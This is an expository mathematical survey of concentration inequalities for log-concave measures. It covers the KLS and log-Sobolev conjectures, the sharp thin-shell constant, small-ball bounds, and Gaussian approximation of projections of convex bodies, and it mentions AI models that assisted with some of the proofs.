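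If the mean of |f − E f| is at most D for every 1-Lipschitz f, the same calculation gives C_P ≤ 26·D², so some 1-Lipschitz function has variance at least about C_P/26. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) describes this as Lipschitz functions essentially saturating the Poincaré inequality, though they need not attain the constant itself. For example, the exponential distribution has C_P = 4, but no 1-Lipschitz function on it has variance above 1. The functions that come close to equality in the Poincaré inequality there have slopes that grow exponentially.

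Without log-concavity, concentration of Lipschitz functions does not imply a Poincaré inequality. Let μ be uniform on the two intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3]. A 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most 3 on this set, so it always stays within 3 of its mean. But the function that is 0 on one interval and 1 on the other has zero slope on both intervals and variance 1/4, so μ has no finite Poincaré constant.

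Concentration also fails for general isotropic measures. One example puts half its mass on each of two thin spherical shells around the origin, with radii √(n/2) and √(3n/2). This measure is isotropic by symmetry, up to a tiny correction for the thickness of the shells. In 10,000 dimensions, |X| is close to either 71 or 122, and the gap between the two values grows like √n.

Heavy tails cause a different problem. The exponential argument shows that if C_P is finite, the tails of every 1-Lipschitz function, including each coordinate, decay at least exponentially. The distribution on the line with density proportional to (1 + x²)^(−3) has finite variance, so we can rescale it to variance one, but it has no Poincaré inequality because its tails decay only like a power of t. Tails like e^(−√t) are also too heavy, since they decay more slowly than any exponential.

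### When are the tails Gaussian?

Many familiar log-concave measures concentrate much better than exponentially, but not all do. If X_1 is a centred exponential, P(X_1 ≥ t) = e^(−(t+1)), so the rate in the general theorem can't exceed 1 and the tail can't be Gaussian. Restricting the theorem to convex bodies doesn't remove these limits. In the isotropic simplex in 10,000 dimensions, the height above a face exceeds its mean by 10 with probability about 1 in 60,000, compared with less than 10^(−23) for a Gaussian of the same variance.

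The usual tool for proving Gaussian tails is the log-Sobolev inequality. For a positive function g, let Ent(g) = E[g log g] − E g·log E g. This is the entropy of g, which is zero if g is constant and grows as g becomes more uneven. The log-Sobolev constant C_LS(μ) is the smallest number for which

Ent(f²) ≤ 2·C_LS·E|∇f|² for every locally Lipschitz f.

It is at least as large as C_P, and for the standard Gaussian both are 1. Applying the inequality to e^(sf/2), with f 1-Lipschitz, gives

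s·M′(s) − M(s)·log M(s) ≤ C_LS·(s²/2)·M(s).

Dividing by s²·M(s) turns the left side into the derivative of (log M(s))/s, which is therefore at most C_LS/2. For f with mean zero, integrating from 0 gives M(s) ≤ e^(C_LS·s²/2) for all s. This calculation is known as the Herbst argument. Markov's inequality then yields

P(|f(X) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−t²/(2C_LS)).

The isotropic cube has C_LS = C_P = 12/π² in every dimension. For t = 10, the Gaussian bound is about 3·10^(−18), while the exponential bound from the same Poincaré constant is about 2·10^(−6).

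*The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) points out that exponential distributions cannot have a finite log-Sobolev constant C_LS, because a finite constant would give them Gaussian tails. The simplex has a finite constant, but in isotropic position the constant grows at least in proportion to the dimension n. A random point is more than halfway up the simplex with probability 2^(−n). In 10,000 dimensions, this probability is compatible with the Gaussian bound only if C_LS is at least about 1,800.

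A log-Sobolev inequality also gives much shorter waiting times for the Langevin diffusion than a Poincaré inequality. The entropy of the particle's density relative to μ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_LS), and a starting chi-squared divergence of e^n corresponds to an entropy of at most about n. The entropy therefore falls to 1 within (C_LS/2)·log n units of time. On the cube in 10,000 dimensions this is under 6 units, while the Poincaré inequality guarantees a chi-squared divergence of 1 only after about 6,080.

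### Do linear functions decide?

A measure with a log-Sobolev inequality has Gaussian tails in every direction. Bizeul asked whether log-concavity makes the reverse true. Call X K-sub-Gaussian if

E e^⟨u, X − EX⟩ ≤ e^(K²|u|²/2) for every vector u.

The log-Sobolev conjecture is that every K-sub-Gaussian log-concave measure has C_LS ≤ C·K², with a universal constant C. Milman also showed that for log-concave measures, Gaussian concentration of Lipschitz functions is equivalent to a log-Sobolev inequality. Bizeul could therefore put this conjecture and KLS in the same form: up to a universal constant, the worst 1-Lipschitz function concentrates no worse than the worst linear function of slope one. Concentration here is exponential for KLS and Gaussian for the log-Sobolev conjecture. The log-Sobolev conjecture has to assume Gaussian tails in every direction, because log-concavity guarantees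 only exponential tails.

KLS does not settle this question. A K-sub-Gaussian measure has variance at most K² in every direction, so KLS gives C_P ≤ 25K² and hence exponential tails, but this argument uses only the variance bound from the sub-Gaussian assumption. Bizeul warned that the results then known on stochastic localization for general log-concave measures could not lead to significant progress, because a proof must use the sub-Gaussian tails somewhere.

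The bounds improved in the same way as those for KLS, but later. Bobkov's 1999 work gave K²·n, and Bizeul lowered this to K²·√n. For a 1-sub-Gaussian measure, Bizeul's estimate is 1 + √(n‖Σ‖) up to a constant factor, which is much better when the variances are small. For example, the uniform measure on the region where the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most √n is sub-Gaussian with a constant of order one. Its variances are only of order 1/n, so the estimate does not depend on the dimension.

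Li and Zadik reached K²·n^(1/4) in November 2026. Their method turns functional inequalities into questions about estimation. Suppose a statistician sees only √t·X + G, where G is standard Gaussian noise, and wants to estimate f(X). For a log-concave measure, the Poincaré inequality with constant C holds exactly when the best estimate has a mean squared error of at least

Var f/(1 + Ct)

for every f and every t > 0. If X is itself a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and f(x) = x, the smallest possible error is 1/(1 + t), so the bound is exact with C = 1. For log-Sobolev inequalities the same equivalence holds with a loss based on entropy in place of squared error. Li and Zadik then compare μ with an auxiliary measure that has a log-Sobolev constant of at most 2/t, and get

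C_LS(μ) ≤ C·(1/t + n·K⁶·t²) for t up to 1/(2K²).

The two terms balance at t = K^(−2)·n^(−1/3), which gives K²·n^(1/3). Adding Bizeul's two-level estimate and Milman's equivalence lowers the exponent to 1/4.

By then OpenAI had announced a proof of the full conjecture, that C_LS ≤ C·K² in every dimension. The manuscript, dated 23 September 2026, was among the 722 that the company released on 6 October. According to Li and Zadik, the proof also uses mutual information estimates and identities from Bayesian estimation. Combined with KLS, the bound would mean that linear functions determine both exponential and Gaussian concentration for log-concave measures, up to universal constants.

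### The infimum-convolution conjecture

A log-Sobolev inequality still treats all directions alike. If 999 coordinates are Gaussian and one is exponential, C_LS is infinite, and KLS gives only exponential tails for functions that depend mainly on the Gaussian coordinates. Latała and Jakub Wojtaszczyk proposed a finer inequality in *On the infimum convolution inequality* (2008). It replaces Euclidean distance by a cost that the measure itself determines,

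Λ*(x) = the largest value of ⟨z, x⟩ − Λ(z) over all vectors z,

where Λ(z) = log E e^⟨z,X⟩ as before. By Markov's inequality, some half-space with x on its boundary has mass at most e^(−Λ*(x)), so moving by x is expensive if X rarely gets that far in some direction. For the standard Gaussian Λ*(x) = |x|²/2. For the two-sided exponential it is roughly quadratic near zero and roughly linear far away.

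A measure satisfies the inequality IC(C) if, for every bounded function f,

E e^(Qf(X)) · E e^(−f(X)) ≤ 1, where Qf(x) = inf over y of { f(y) + Λ*((x − y)/C) }.

To apply this to a set A, let f be 0 on A and very large elsewhere. Then Qf(x) becomes the least cost of getting from A to x, and the probability that this cost is at least p is at most e^(−p)/μ(A). In the example with 999 Gaussian coordinates, the bound is Gaussian for moves along those coordinates and exponential for moves along the remaining one.

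Latała and Wojtaszczyk conjectured that every symmetric log-concave measure (one where X and −X have the same distribution) satisfies IC(C) with a universal constant C. They proved this with C = 48 when the coordinates are independent, and *On the infimum convolution inequalities with improved constants* (2018) lowers the constant to about 9.62.

For symmetric measures this conjecture implies KLS. Take X isotropic, so that Λ*(x) is close to |x|²/2 for small x, and apply IC(C) to a small multiple εg of a smooth function g. To second order in ε, Qf is εg − ε²C²|∇g|²/2. Expanding the two exponentials, the terms of first order cancel and those of second order give

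Var g ≤ (C²/2)·E|∇g|².

IC(C) implies C_P ≤ C²/2. It also implies Bizeul's conjecture for symmetric measures. If X is K-sub-Gaussian, then Λ*(x) is at least |x|²/(2K²), so the bound for sets gives Gaussian concentration. Milman's equivalence then gives the log-Sobolev inequality that Bizeul conjectured.

KLS is not known to imply the infimum-convolution conjecture in return. A Poincaré inequality gives, at best, a cost that is quadratic for short moves, linear for long ones, and the same in every direction. The conjecture's cost Λ* can be far larger, and for a convex body it is infinite for any x outside the body. For symmetric measures, the conjecture would also imply Haozhou Zhang's theorem on norms, which has now been proved without it. The general infimum-convolution conjecture still appears to be open.

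## What does KLS add to the thin-shell theorem?

KLS adds an exponential bound on the chance that a random point lies unusually far from the centre, but it doesn't improve what was known about the typical distance. For isotropic log-concave X, the thin-shell theorem already gave Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn, which keeps |X| within a bounded distance of √n on average. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (Klartag and Lehec, 2025) proved this fifteen months before KLS was proved. *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (Chen and Klartag, July 2026) showed that the best value of C is 8, whereas KLS with C_P ≤ 25 gives only C = 100.

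### The variance conjecture

Isotropy alone bounds the variance of |X| only by n. The measure on two spherical shells in the last section shows that this is the right order without log-concavity. Anttila, Ball and Perissinaki conjectured that convexity rules such examples out. In their version there is a sequence ε_n tending to zero for which

P(| |X| − √n | ≥ ε_n·√n) ≤ ε_n.

The thin-shell question arose from work on the central limit theorem for convex bodies, because a body whose mass is concentrated in a thin shell has mostly near-Gaussian one-dimensional projections. Bobkov and Koldobsky then asked whether Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn, now called the variance conjecture, and noted that KLS would imply it.

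To get from |X|² to |X|, write |X|² − n as (|X| − √n)(|X| + √n). The second factor is at least √n, so

E(|X| − √n)² ≤ E(|X|² − n)²/n ≤ C.

This step is loose, since the second factor is usually close to 2√n. In high dimensions, the standard deviation of |X| is therefore about 1/(2√n) times that of |X|².

When the coordinates are independent copies of X_1, the variance of |X|² is n(E X_1⁴ − 1). The ball and the simplex need separate calculations.

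| Isotropic measure | Variance of the squared distance from the origin | Standard deviation of the distance when n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | 4n/(n+4) | 0.01 |
| Cube | 0.8n | 0.45 |
| Standard Gaussian | 2n | 0.71 |
| Regular simplex | 4n(n+1)²/((n+3)(n+4)) | 1.00 |
| Product of two-sided exponentials | 5n | 1.12 |
| Product of centred exponentials | 8n | 1.41 |

In 10,000 dimensions the shell has radius 100, so even in the worst of these examples its thickness is only 1 or 2 percent of its radius.

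### What the Poincaré inequality gives

The function f(x) = |x|² has gradient 2x, and the mean of |2X|² is 4n. As Bizeul and colleagues note, the Poincaré inequality therefore gives the thin-shell theorem in one line:

Var(|X|²) ≤ 4n·C_P ≤ 100n.

Applying it to f(x) = |x|, whose slope is one, gives Var|X| ≤ 25.

Lowering the constant 25 could not make the first bound sharp, because the best constant in KLS is at least 4. Even with a constant of 4, this argument gives 16n, which is twice the true maximum.

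Conversely, Eldan showed in 2013 that a thin-shell bound implies a KLS bound with a loss of some power of log n. The 2025 proof of the thin-shell theorem therefore didn't settle KLS, which concerns every function rather than just the one in that theorem.

### The 2025 proof

Klartag gave the first nontrivial bound on the width of the shell in 2007, of order √n/log n. Later improvements mostly followed progress on KLS, until Qingyang Guan proved a bound of order log log n in December 2024. According to *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities*, earlier approaches needed sophisticated spectral theory, while the 2025 proof mainly uses optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

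The first step replaces the variance by a different quantity. For a function u with mean zero, let ‖u‖₋₁ be the largest value of E[u(X)g(X)] over functions g with E|∇g|² ≤ 1. This is small if u has little correlation with any gently sloping function. Franck Barthe and Klartag had proved that, for log-concave measures,

Var f ≤ ‖∂_1 f‖₋₁² + … + ‖∂_n f‖₋₁²

whenever all the partial derivatives of f have mean zero. The partial derivatives of |x|² are 2x_1, …, 2x_n, so

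Var(|X|²) ≤ 4·(‖x_1‖₋₁² + … + ‖x_n‖₋₁²).

It is enough to show that the sum in brackets is at most Cn. KLS would bound each term by C_P, but this step requires only a bound on their average.

These terms can be interpreted through transport. Suppose we tilt μ slightly in the direction of the i-th coordinate, by multiplying its density by e^(εx_i) and rescaling, and then pair each random point of μ with a random point of the tilted measure. For small ε, the norm ‖x_i‖₋₁ is at most the root mean square distance between paired points divided by ε, for any pairing. So the problem is to find a pairing that makes this distance small.

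Klartag and Lehec build one from the noisy observation process described earlier, θ_t = tX + W_t. The same path can be generated without choosing X first, by adding to each Brownian step a drift equal to the observer's current estimate of X. As t grows, θ_t/t converges to a random point of μ. If the path starts at a vector z instead of zero, the limit is a random point of the tilt μ_z. Running two paths from nearby starting points with the same Brownian steps therefore produces the required pair. This is called parallel coupling, whereas the heat-flow argument for cuts uses mirrored steps.

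The noise cancels when one path is subtracted from the other. Only the difference between the drifts remains, and the covariance matrix of μ_t controls it. Because μ is log-concave, every eigenvalue of that matrix is at most 1/t, and it follows that the distance between the paths, divided by t, never increases. One can therefore stop at time 1 and use the distance at that point as an upper bound. If λ_1(t) ≥ … ≥ λ_n(t) are the eigenvalues, the result is

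‖x_1‖₋₁² + … + ‖x_n‖₋₁² ≤ E Σ_k exp(2∫_0^1 λ_k(t) dt).

For the standard Gaussian, every λ_k(t) equals 1/(1+t). The right side is then 4n, while the left side is n.

For a general measure, all the eigenvalues start at 1, and the danger is that some grow quickly. Let τ_k be the first time that λ_k exceeds 3. Up to τ_k the integral of λ_k is at most 3, and afterwards the bound 1/t adds at most log(1/τ_k), so the k-th term is at most about e⁶/τ_k². By adapting Guan's technique, Klartag and Lehec show that the chance of τ_k ≤ t is at most

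C·(n/k)·exp(−t^(−1/8)).

The average of 1/τ_k² is then at most of order (1 + log(n/k))^16. For the largest eigenvalue, this bound is a power of log n. But n/k is small for most k, so the sum of the bounds over all k is at most Cn.

Thin shell was easier than KLS because a few large eigenvalues, which blocked the older approach to KLS, don't matter in a sum over n directions. However, the proof as written gives a constant C above 10^18.

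### The sharp constant

Chen and Klartag bound the same sum by 2n, so Var(|X|²) is at most 8n. After discussions with Klartag, Chen directed GPT-5.6 Pro to an earlier paper of Klartag's and suggested a bootstrap argument, and the model then found the proof. Chen and Klartag checked and rewrote it.

The proof uses a convex function φ with two properties. First, e^(−φ) is a probability density. Second, if Y is a random point with this density, then the gradient ∇φ(Y) has distribution μ. Dario Cordero-Erausquin and Klartag had shown that such a φ exists for every measure with mean zero that does not lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and μ is then called the moment measure of φ. Write H for the Hessian of φ and ρ for the density of μ. Changing variables from Y to ∇φ(Y) gives the Monge–Ampère equation

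ρ(∇φ)·det H = e^(−φ).

For the centred exponential distribution on the line, φ(y) = e^y − y. Then e^Y is an exponential variable with mean one, ∇φ(Y) = e^Y − 1 is its centred version, and H = e^Y.

Integration by parts turns averages over X = ∇φ(Y) into averages involving H:

E[X_i g(X)] = E[Σ_j H_ij ∂_j g(X)].

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the ‖x_i‖₋₁² is at most N = E|H|², where |H|² is the sum of the squared entries of H. Putting g(x) = x_j in the same formula shows that the mean of H is the identity matrix. We now need to prove that N ≤ 2n.

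Let D measure how quickly H varies from place to place:

D = Σ_ij E⟨H^(−1)∇H_ij, ∇H_ij⟩.

The Brascamp–Lieb inequality for the density e^(−φ) bounds the variance of each entry of H by the matching term of D. Since the mean of H is the identity, the variances sum to N − n, so N − n ≤ D.

The Monge–Ampère equation provides a bound in the other direction. Taking logarithms, differentiating twice, multiplying by H and averaging gives

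N = D + A + Q.

The term A is nonnegative because −log ρ is convex. The term Q contains the same squared third derivatives of φ as D, but with different weights. Third derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation, which allows one to average the weights over the three indices and write Q − D as a sum of squares. So Q ≥ D and N ≥ 2D. Combining the two bounds,

N − n ≤ D ≤ N/2,

and hence N ≤ 2n.

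The centred exponential gives equality at every step. There −log ρ is linear, so A = 0, while H = e^Y has mean square 2 and D = 1. The constant 8 can also be checked directly, since the centred exponential has fourth moment 9 and its square therefore has variance 9 − 1 = 8. With n independent coordinates of this kind, the squared norm has variance 8n.

For convex bodies the maximum is about half as large. Chen and Klartag prove that the regular simplex has the largest variance of the squared distance among convex bodies, and the formula in the table approaches 4n. One can obtain a product of centred exponentials in one more dimension by multiplying a random point of the simplex by a suitable independent random factor, recording that factor as an extra coordinate, and rescaling. The random factor contributes the other half of the product's variance, also about 4n.

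### Every quadratic form

Letwin extended the argument from |x|² to all quadratic forms, which gave the inequality used in the October proofs of KLS:

Var⟨MX, X⟩ ≤ 8·Tr(M²) for every symmetric matrix M.

Here Tr(M²) is the sum of the squared entries of M. If M has no negative eigenvalues, most of the proof carries over with M^(1/2)·H·M^(1/2) in place of H. But a linear change of coordinates alters the Barthe–Klartag inequality, so Letwin applies it after stretching space by |M|^(1/2), where |M| is M with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. Klartag and Lehec credit Bizeul with a simpler derivation.

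For the product of centred exponentials, expanding the square gives

Var⟨MX, X⟩ = 8·Σ_i M_ii² + 2·Σ_(i≠j) M_ij².

Letwin's inequality is therefore an equality for every diagonal M, whatever the signs of its entries. The form X_1X_2 has no diagonal terms, and its variance is only a quarter of the bound.

The inequality also gives a thin-shell theorem for measures that are not isotropic. If Y is log-concave with mean zero and covariance Σ, then

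Var(|Y|²) ≤ 8·Tr(Σ²),

while the mean of |Y|² is Tr Σ. Define the effective dimension as d = (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²). This is n for an isotropic measure and close to one if nearly all the variance is in one direction. The standard deviation of |Y|² is at most √(8/d) times its mean.

The box from the section on Poincaré constants, with one side of length 10 and 9,999 sides of length 1, has an effective dimension of about 5,100. Letwin's inequality bounds the variance of |Y|² by about 1,100, while KLS gives a bound of 100·‖Σ‖·Tr Σ, or about 700,000. The KLS bound is much larger because it applies the largest variance to every direction, although only one of the 10,000 directions has that variance.

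### Points far from the centre

Since |x| is a 1-Lipschitz function, the exponential bound from the last section applies to it. That bound is centred at E|X|, which is below √n by at most 8/√n. After adjusting the constants,

P(| |X| − √n | ≥ s√n) ≤ 2·exp(−cs√n) for every s > 0.

Guédon and Milman (2010), in *Interpolating Thin-Shell and Sharp Large-Deviation Estimates For Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, pointed out that KLS would imply a bound of this form. What they could prove at the time was

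P(| |X| − √n | ≥ s√n) ≤ C·exp(−c√n·min(s³, s)).

The two exponents agree when s is at least one. Grigoris Paouris had already proved the upper-tail bound for s above some constant, and an exponent of order √n is the best possible there. For example, in the product of centred exponentials, the first coordinate exceeds 2√n with probability e^(−2√n−1). When it does, the point is at least twice its typical distance from the origin.

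The difference is large for small s. In 10,000 dimensions with s = 0.1, s√n is 10 and √n·s³ is 0.1. In terms of the deviation t = s√n, the older bound gives no information until t is of order n^(1/3), while the KLS bound becomes useful once t exceeds a constant independent of n.

Later work had closed most of this gap before October 2026. Klartag and Lehec combined their thin-shell theorem with a general inequality for polynomials to get the bound C·exp(−c√t), which doesn't depend on the dimension but decays more slowly. After Letwin's bound on ψ_n, the only factor left to remove with KLS was (log n)^(1/4) in the exponent, which is about 1.7 in 10,000 dimensions.

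When n = 10,000, the explicit constants make the exponential tail bound stronger than Chebyshev's once t exceeds about 23. Here √n = 100, so if |X| is at least 100 + t, then |X|² exceeds its mean by at least 200t + t². Chebyshev's inequality with the sharp variance bound therefore limits the probability that |X| ≥ 100 + t to 80,000/(200t + t²)². With C_P ≤ 25, the exponential argument bounds the same probability by the smaller of 1.72·e^(−t/5) and 12.5·e^(−0.36t).

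| Excess t over the usual distance of 100 | Bound from the sharp variance | Bound from KLS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 50 | 5·10^(−4) | 2·10^(−7) |
| 100 | 9·10^(−5) | 3·10^(−15) |

The variance bound is better up to about t = 23, after which the exponential bound from KLS is better by a rapidly growing margin. If the best constant in KLS turned out to be 4, the exponential bound would become better at about t = 6.

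### Points close to the centre

On the other side of the shell, a much stronger bound holds without KLS. Brazitikos and Milman (2026), in *Thin-Shell implies small-ball deviation via Gaussian tilts*, proved in August 2026 that

P(|X| ≤ ε√n) ≤ exp(−(n/8)·(1 − ε² + ε² log ε²)) for 0 < ε < 1.

For a deviation t much smaller than √n, the right side is about e^(−t²/4), a Gaussian tail. The outward and inward tails differ because a single huge coordinate can put a point far from the centre, whereas a point can be close to the centre only if nearly all its coordinates are small.

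The proof multiplies the density of μ by e^(−r|x|²/2), which gives more weight to points near the origin, and rescales it to total mass one. As r increases from zero, the mean m(r) of |x|² under the new measure falls from n, at a rate equal to half the variance of |x|² under that measure. If m(r) doesn't fall too fast, μ cannot have much mass near the origin.

To control it, Brazitikos and Milman follow the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, Φ(r), which starts at zero. Its derivative is minus half the covariance between |x|² and the squared distance from the mean in isotropic coordinates. The measure remains log-concave for every r, so the sharp thin-shell bound applies to the second of these variables. Cauchy–Schwarz and integration then give

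−Φ(r) ≤ √(4nr·(n − m(r))).

On the other hand, −Φ(r) is at least n − m(r), because −log λ ≥ 1 − λ for every eigenvalue λ. Together these give n − m(r) ≤ 4nr, and substituting this back gives −Φ(r) ≤ 4nr. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, m(r)/n is at least the n-th root of the determinant, so

m(r) ≥ n·e^(−4r).

The logarithm of E e^(−r|X|²/2) has derivative −m(r)/2. Integrating gives

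E e^(−r|X|²/2) ≤ exp(−(n/8)·(1 − e^(−4r))),

and Markov's inequality with e^(−4r) = ε² finishes the proof.

The only deep result the proof uses is the thin-shell theorem, which it applies to every measure that appears in the argument. A Poincaré inequality could replace the theorem, since it also implies a thin-shell bound, but the constant would be worse. Using KLS directly, through the exponential tail of |X|, gives a much weaker bound. In 10,000 dimensions, it bounds the probability that |X| ≤ 50 by about 2·10^(−7), while Brazitikos and Milman get about 10^(−219). Even for |X| ≤ 90, their bound is about 3·10^(−11).

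The coefficient 1/4 in e^(−t²/4) is the best possible, because |X| has variance close to 2 for the product of centred exponentials, and a Gaussian variable with variance 2 has exactly this tail. The Gaussian measure shows that for a fixed ε the exponent must be proportional to n. For very small ε the formula is weak because it never drops below e^(−n/8). A bound of the form (Cε)^n holds there and is equivalent to the slicing theorem.

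The small-ball bound also improves the variance of |X| itself. In 10,000 dimensions, points with |X| < 90 are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to E(|X| − 100)². For all other points |X| + 100 is at least 190, so

E(|X| − 100)² ≤ 80,000/190² + 10^(−6) < 2.22.

The product of centred exponentials comes close to this, with a variance of about 2. KLS gives an upper bound of 25, which would fall to 4 with the best constant one could hope for.

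Brazitikos and Milman use Letwin's inequality to extend the small-ball bound to measures that are not isotropic. Their version replaces √n with √(Tr Σ), and the n in the exponent with the effective dimension d. For the box with one long side, the probability that a random point lies within ½√(Tr Σ) of the centre is at most about 10^(−112).

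## How close to Gaussian are the projections of a convex body?

In most directions, the projections are very close to Gaussian. Let X be a random point from an isotropic log-concave measure μ on ℝⁿ, and θ a uniformly random unit vector. The distribution of ⟨X, θ⟩ typically differs from the standard Gaussian by at most C/n, where C is a constant. The KLS theorem gives almost this rate, and another proof from October 2026 gives the full rate without KLS.

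In 2007 Klartag, in *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets*, proved the first general theorem of this kind. There are two sequences ε_n and δ_n, both tending to zero, such that for every isotropic log-concave X all but a fraction δ_n of directions θ satisfy

|P(⟨X, θ⟩ ∈ A) − P(Z ∈ A)| ≤ ε_n for every set A,

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The classical central limit theorem needs independent (or nearly independent) summands, while here the coordinates of X can depend on one another in any way that log-concavity allows. Without isotropy, every high-dimensional convex body still has at least one nearly Gaussian projection.

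Klartag's original bound on ε_n decreased slowly with n. It was of order √(log log n / log n), which is still about 0.49 in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring the constant factor. A follow-up, *Power-law estimates for the central limit theorem for convex sets*, replaced it with a negative power of n.

### The role of the distance from the origin

Maxwell knew that each coordinate of a uniformly random point on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly Gaussian. On the sphere of radius √n in ℝⁿ, the density of one coordinate is proportional to (1 − t²/n)^((n−3)/2), which tends to e^(−t²/2) as n grows. By symmetry, the projection onto any direction has the same distribution. The coordinates are not independent, since their squares add up to n.

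For a general X, suppose first that we draw both X and θ at random. Then ⟨X, θ⟩ has the same distribution as |X| times one coordinate of a uniform point on the unit sphere, so its distribution depends only on that of |X|. If |X| is nearly always close to √n, then ⟨X, θ⟩ is nearly Gaussian.

This describes the average over all directions, but most individual directions give nearly the same distribution. For a log-concave measure and a fixed t, the probability P(⟨X, θ⟩ ≤ t) is a Lipschitz function of θ with a universal constant. Such a function is almost constant on a high-dimensional sphere, with fluctuations of order at most 1/√n. Klartag traces this principle to Sudakov and to Diaconis and Freedman, and credits Anttila, Ball and Perissinaki with a sharper version for convex bodies.

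The fourth moment shows how the width of the shell enters. Write v for Var(|X|²)/n. Averaging over X and θ gives

E⟨X, θ⟩⁴ = 3 + 3(v − 2)/(n + 2),

whereas a standard Gaussian has fourth moment 3. By the sharp thin-shell theorem v is at most 8, so the average fourth moment differs from 3 by at most 18/(n + 2).

The earlier example of two spherical shells is not log-concave, and its typical projection is close to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1/2 and 3/2. The projection's fourth moment tends to 3.75, and the projection does not become Gaussian, however high the dimension.

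### Why "most" cannot become "all"

The Kolmogorov distance between two distributions on the line is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. For a direction θ, let

d(θ) = max over t of |P(⟨X, θ⟩ ≤ t) − P(Z ≤ t)|.

The projection of the isotropic cube onto a coordinate axis is uniform on [−√3, √3], and its Kolmogorov distance from the Gaussian is 0.057 in every dimension. Rotating the cube can point this axis in any direction, so no fixed θ gives a nearly Gaussian projection for every isotropic convex body. For unconditional measures, however, Klartag showed that the projection onto the main diagonal, the direction whose coordinates all equal 1/√n, is always nearly Gaussian when n is large.

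A later theorem of Klartag bounds d(θ) by C·(θ_1⁴ + … + θ_n⁴) for unconditional log-concave measures. This sum is 1 when θ lies on a coordinate axis, and it averages 3/(n+2) over the sphere. It is large only if a few coordinates of θ account for much of its length, which is rare for a random direction.

When the projection is close to Gaussian, the standard Edgeworth expansion gives d(θ) to leading order. If γ and κ are the third and fourth cumulants of ⟨X, θ⟩, then d(θ) is about the maximum over t of

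φ(t)·|γ(t² − 1)/6 + κ(t³ − 3t)/24|,

where φ is the Gaussian density. For large n this gives the following values, with exact calculations for the cube and the exponentials on the coordinate axis.

| Isotropic measure | Typical direction | Main diagonal | Coordinate axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean ball | 0.14/n | 0.14/n | 0.14/n |
| Cube | 0.08/n | 0.03/n | 0.057 |
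| Product of centred exponentials | 0.7/n | 0.13/√n | 0.159 |

### Comparison with Berry–Esseen

For a sum of n independent variables with equal weights, such as the projection of a product measure onto the main diagonal, the classical Berry–Esseen theorem gives a rate of 1/√n. The exponentials in the table show that log-concavity alone does not improve this rate. Projections in a typical direction are much closer to Gaussian. In 10,000 dimensions, the projection of the exponential product is about 0.0013 from Gaussian along the diagonal and about 0.00007 in a typical direction.

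The difference comes from skewness. A centred exponential has third moment 2, so the third moment of the projection is 2(θ_1³ + … + θ_n³). On the diagonal, all the terms are positive and add to 2/√n. A random θ has positive and negative coordinates, so most of the sum cancels. The root mean square of the third moment is then about 7.7/n, the same order as the effect of the fourth cumulant.

Dependent coordinates do not spoil this cancellation. Let T be the array of third moments E[X_i X_j X_k], and let b be the vector E[|X|²X]. The average over θ of the squared third moment of ⟨X, θ⟩ is

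(6|T|² + 9|b|²) / (n(n+2)(n+4)).

Chen and Klartag proved that |T|² ≤ 4n, with equality for centred exponentials. The sharp thin-shell theorem and Cauchy–Schwarz give |b|² ≤ 8n. Together, these bounds imply that the skewness of every isotropic log-concave measure in a typical direction is at most of order 1/n.

### Rates with and without a Poincaré inequality

A thin-shell bound together with bounded third absolute moments of linear functions, which log-concavity guarantees, gives an average Kolmogorov distance of order 1/√n. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2020), in *Poincaré Inequalities and Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums*, used a Poincaré inequality to get much closer to 1/n. For every isotropic X with mean zero, log-concave or not, they proved that

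the average of d(θ) over the sphere ≤ C·C_P·(log n)/n.

With C_P ≤ 25, the KLS theorem makes this C·(log n)/n for every isotropic log-concave measure.

For symmetric measures, a weaker assumption is enough. The same three researchers showed in *Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums under a Second Order Correlation Condition* (2019) that C_P can be replaced by the smallest Λ for which Var⟨MX, X⟩ ≤ Λ·|M|² for every matrix M. A Poincaré inequality gives Λ ≤ 4C_P, and so Λ ≤ 100 with the constant from KLS, but Letwin's inequality for quadratic forms gives Λ ≤ 8. Letwin pointed out in July 2026 that the rate (log n)/n therefore holds for all symmetric isotropic log-concave measures.

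In October, Klartag (2026) removed the logarithm in *Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals*, proving that the root mean square of d(θ) over the sphere is at most C/n, with or without symmetry. The cube shows that this order is the best possible. Klartag says the proofs are mostly ChatGPT's simplifications of the earlier arguments by Bobkov and colleagues.

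The proof starts from an exact formula. Let ν be the difference between μ and the standard Gaussian measure. Square the gap between the two distribution functions, integrate over t and average over θ. The result is

−c_n ∬ (|x − y|/√(2n)) dν(x) dν(y), with c_n ≤ 1.

Two independent random points are usually about √(2n) apart, so u = |x − y|²/(2n) − 1 is small, and one can expand

√(1+u) = 1 + u/2 − u²/8 + u³/16 + …

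Every monomial in the terms up to u² has degree at most two in x or in y. Since μ and the Gaussian have the same moments up to order two, these terms integrate to zero. The integral of u³ is −(12|b|² + 8|T|²)/(2n)³, which is O(1/n²) by the third-moment bounds.

The remainder is of the order of the mean of u⁴. For independent copies X and X′, the vector (X − X′)/√2 is again isotropic and log-concave, so the thin-shell theorem and a standard comparison between moments of polynomials bound the remainder by C/n² as well. A similar formula with 1/|x − y| controls the densities, and the two estimates together bound the Kolmogorov distance. This proof uses the thin-shell theorem and the bound on |T|, but no Poincaré inequality for general functions.

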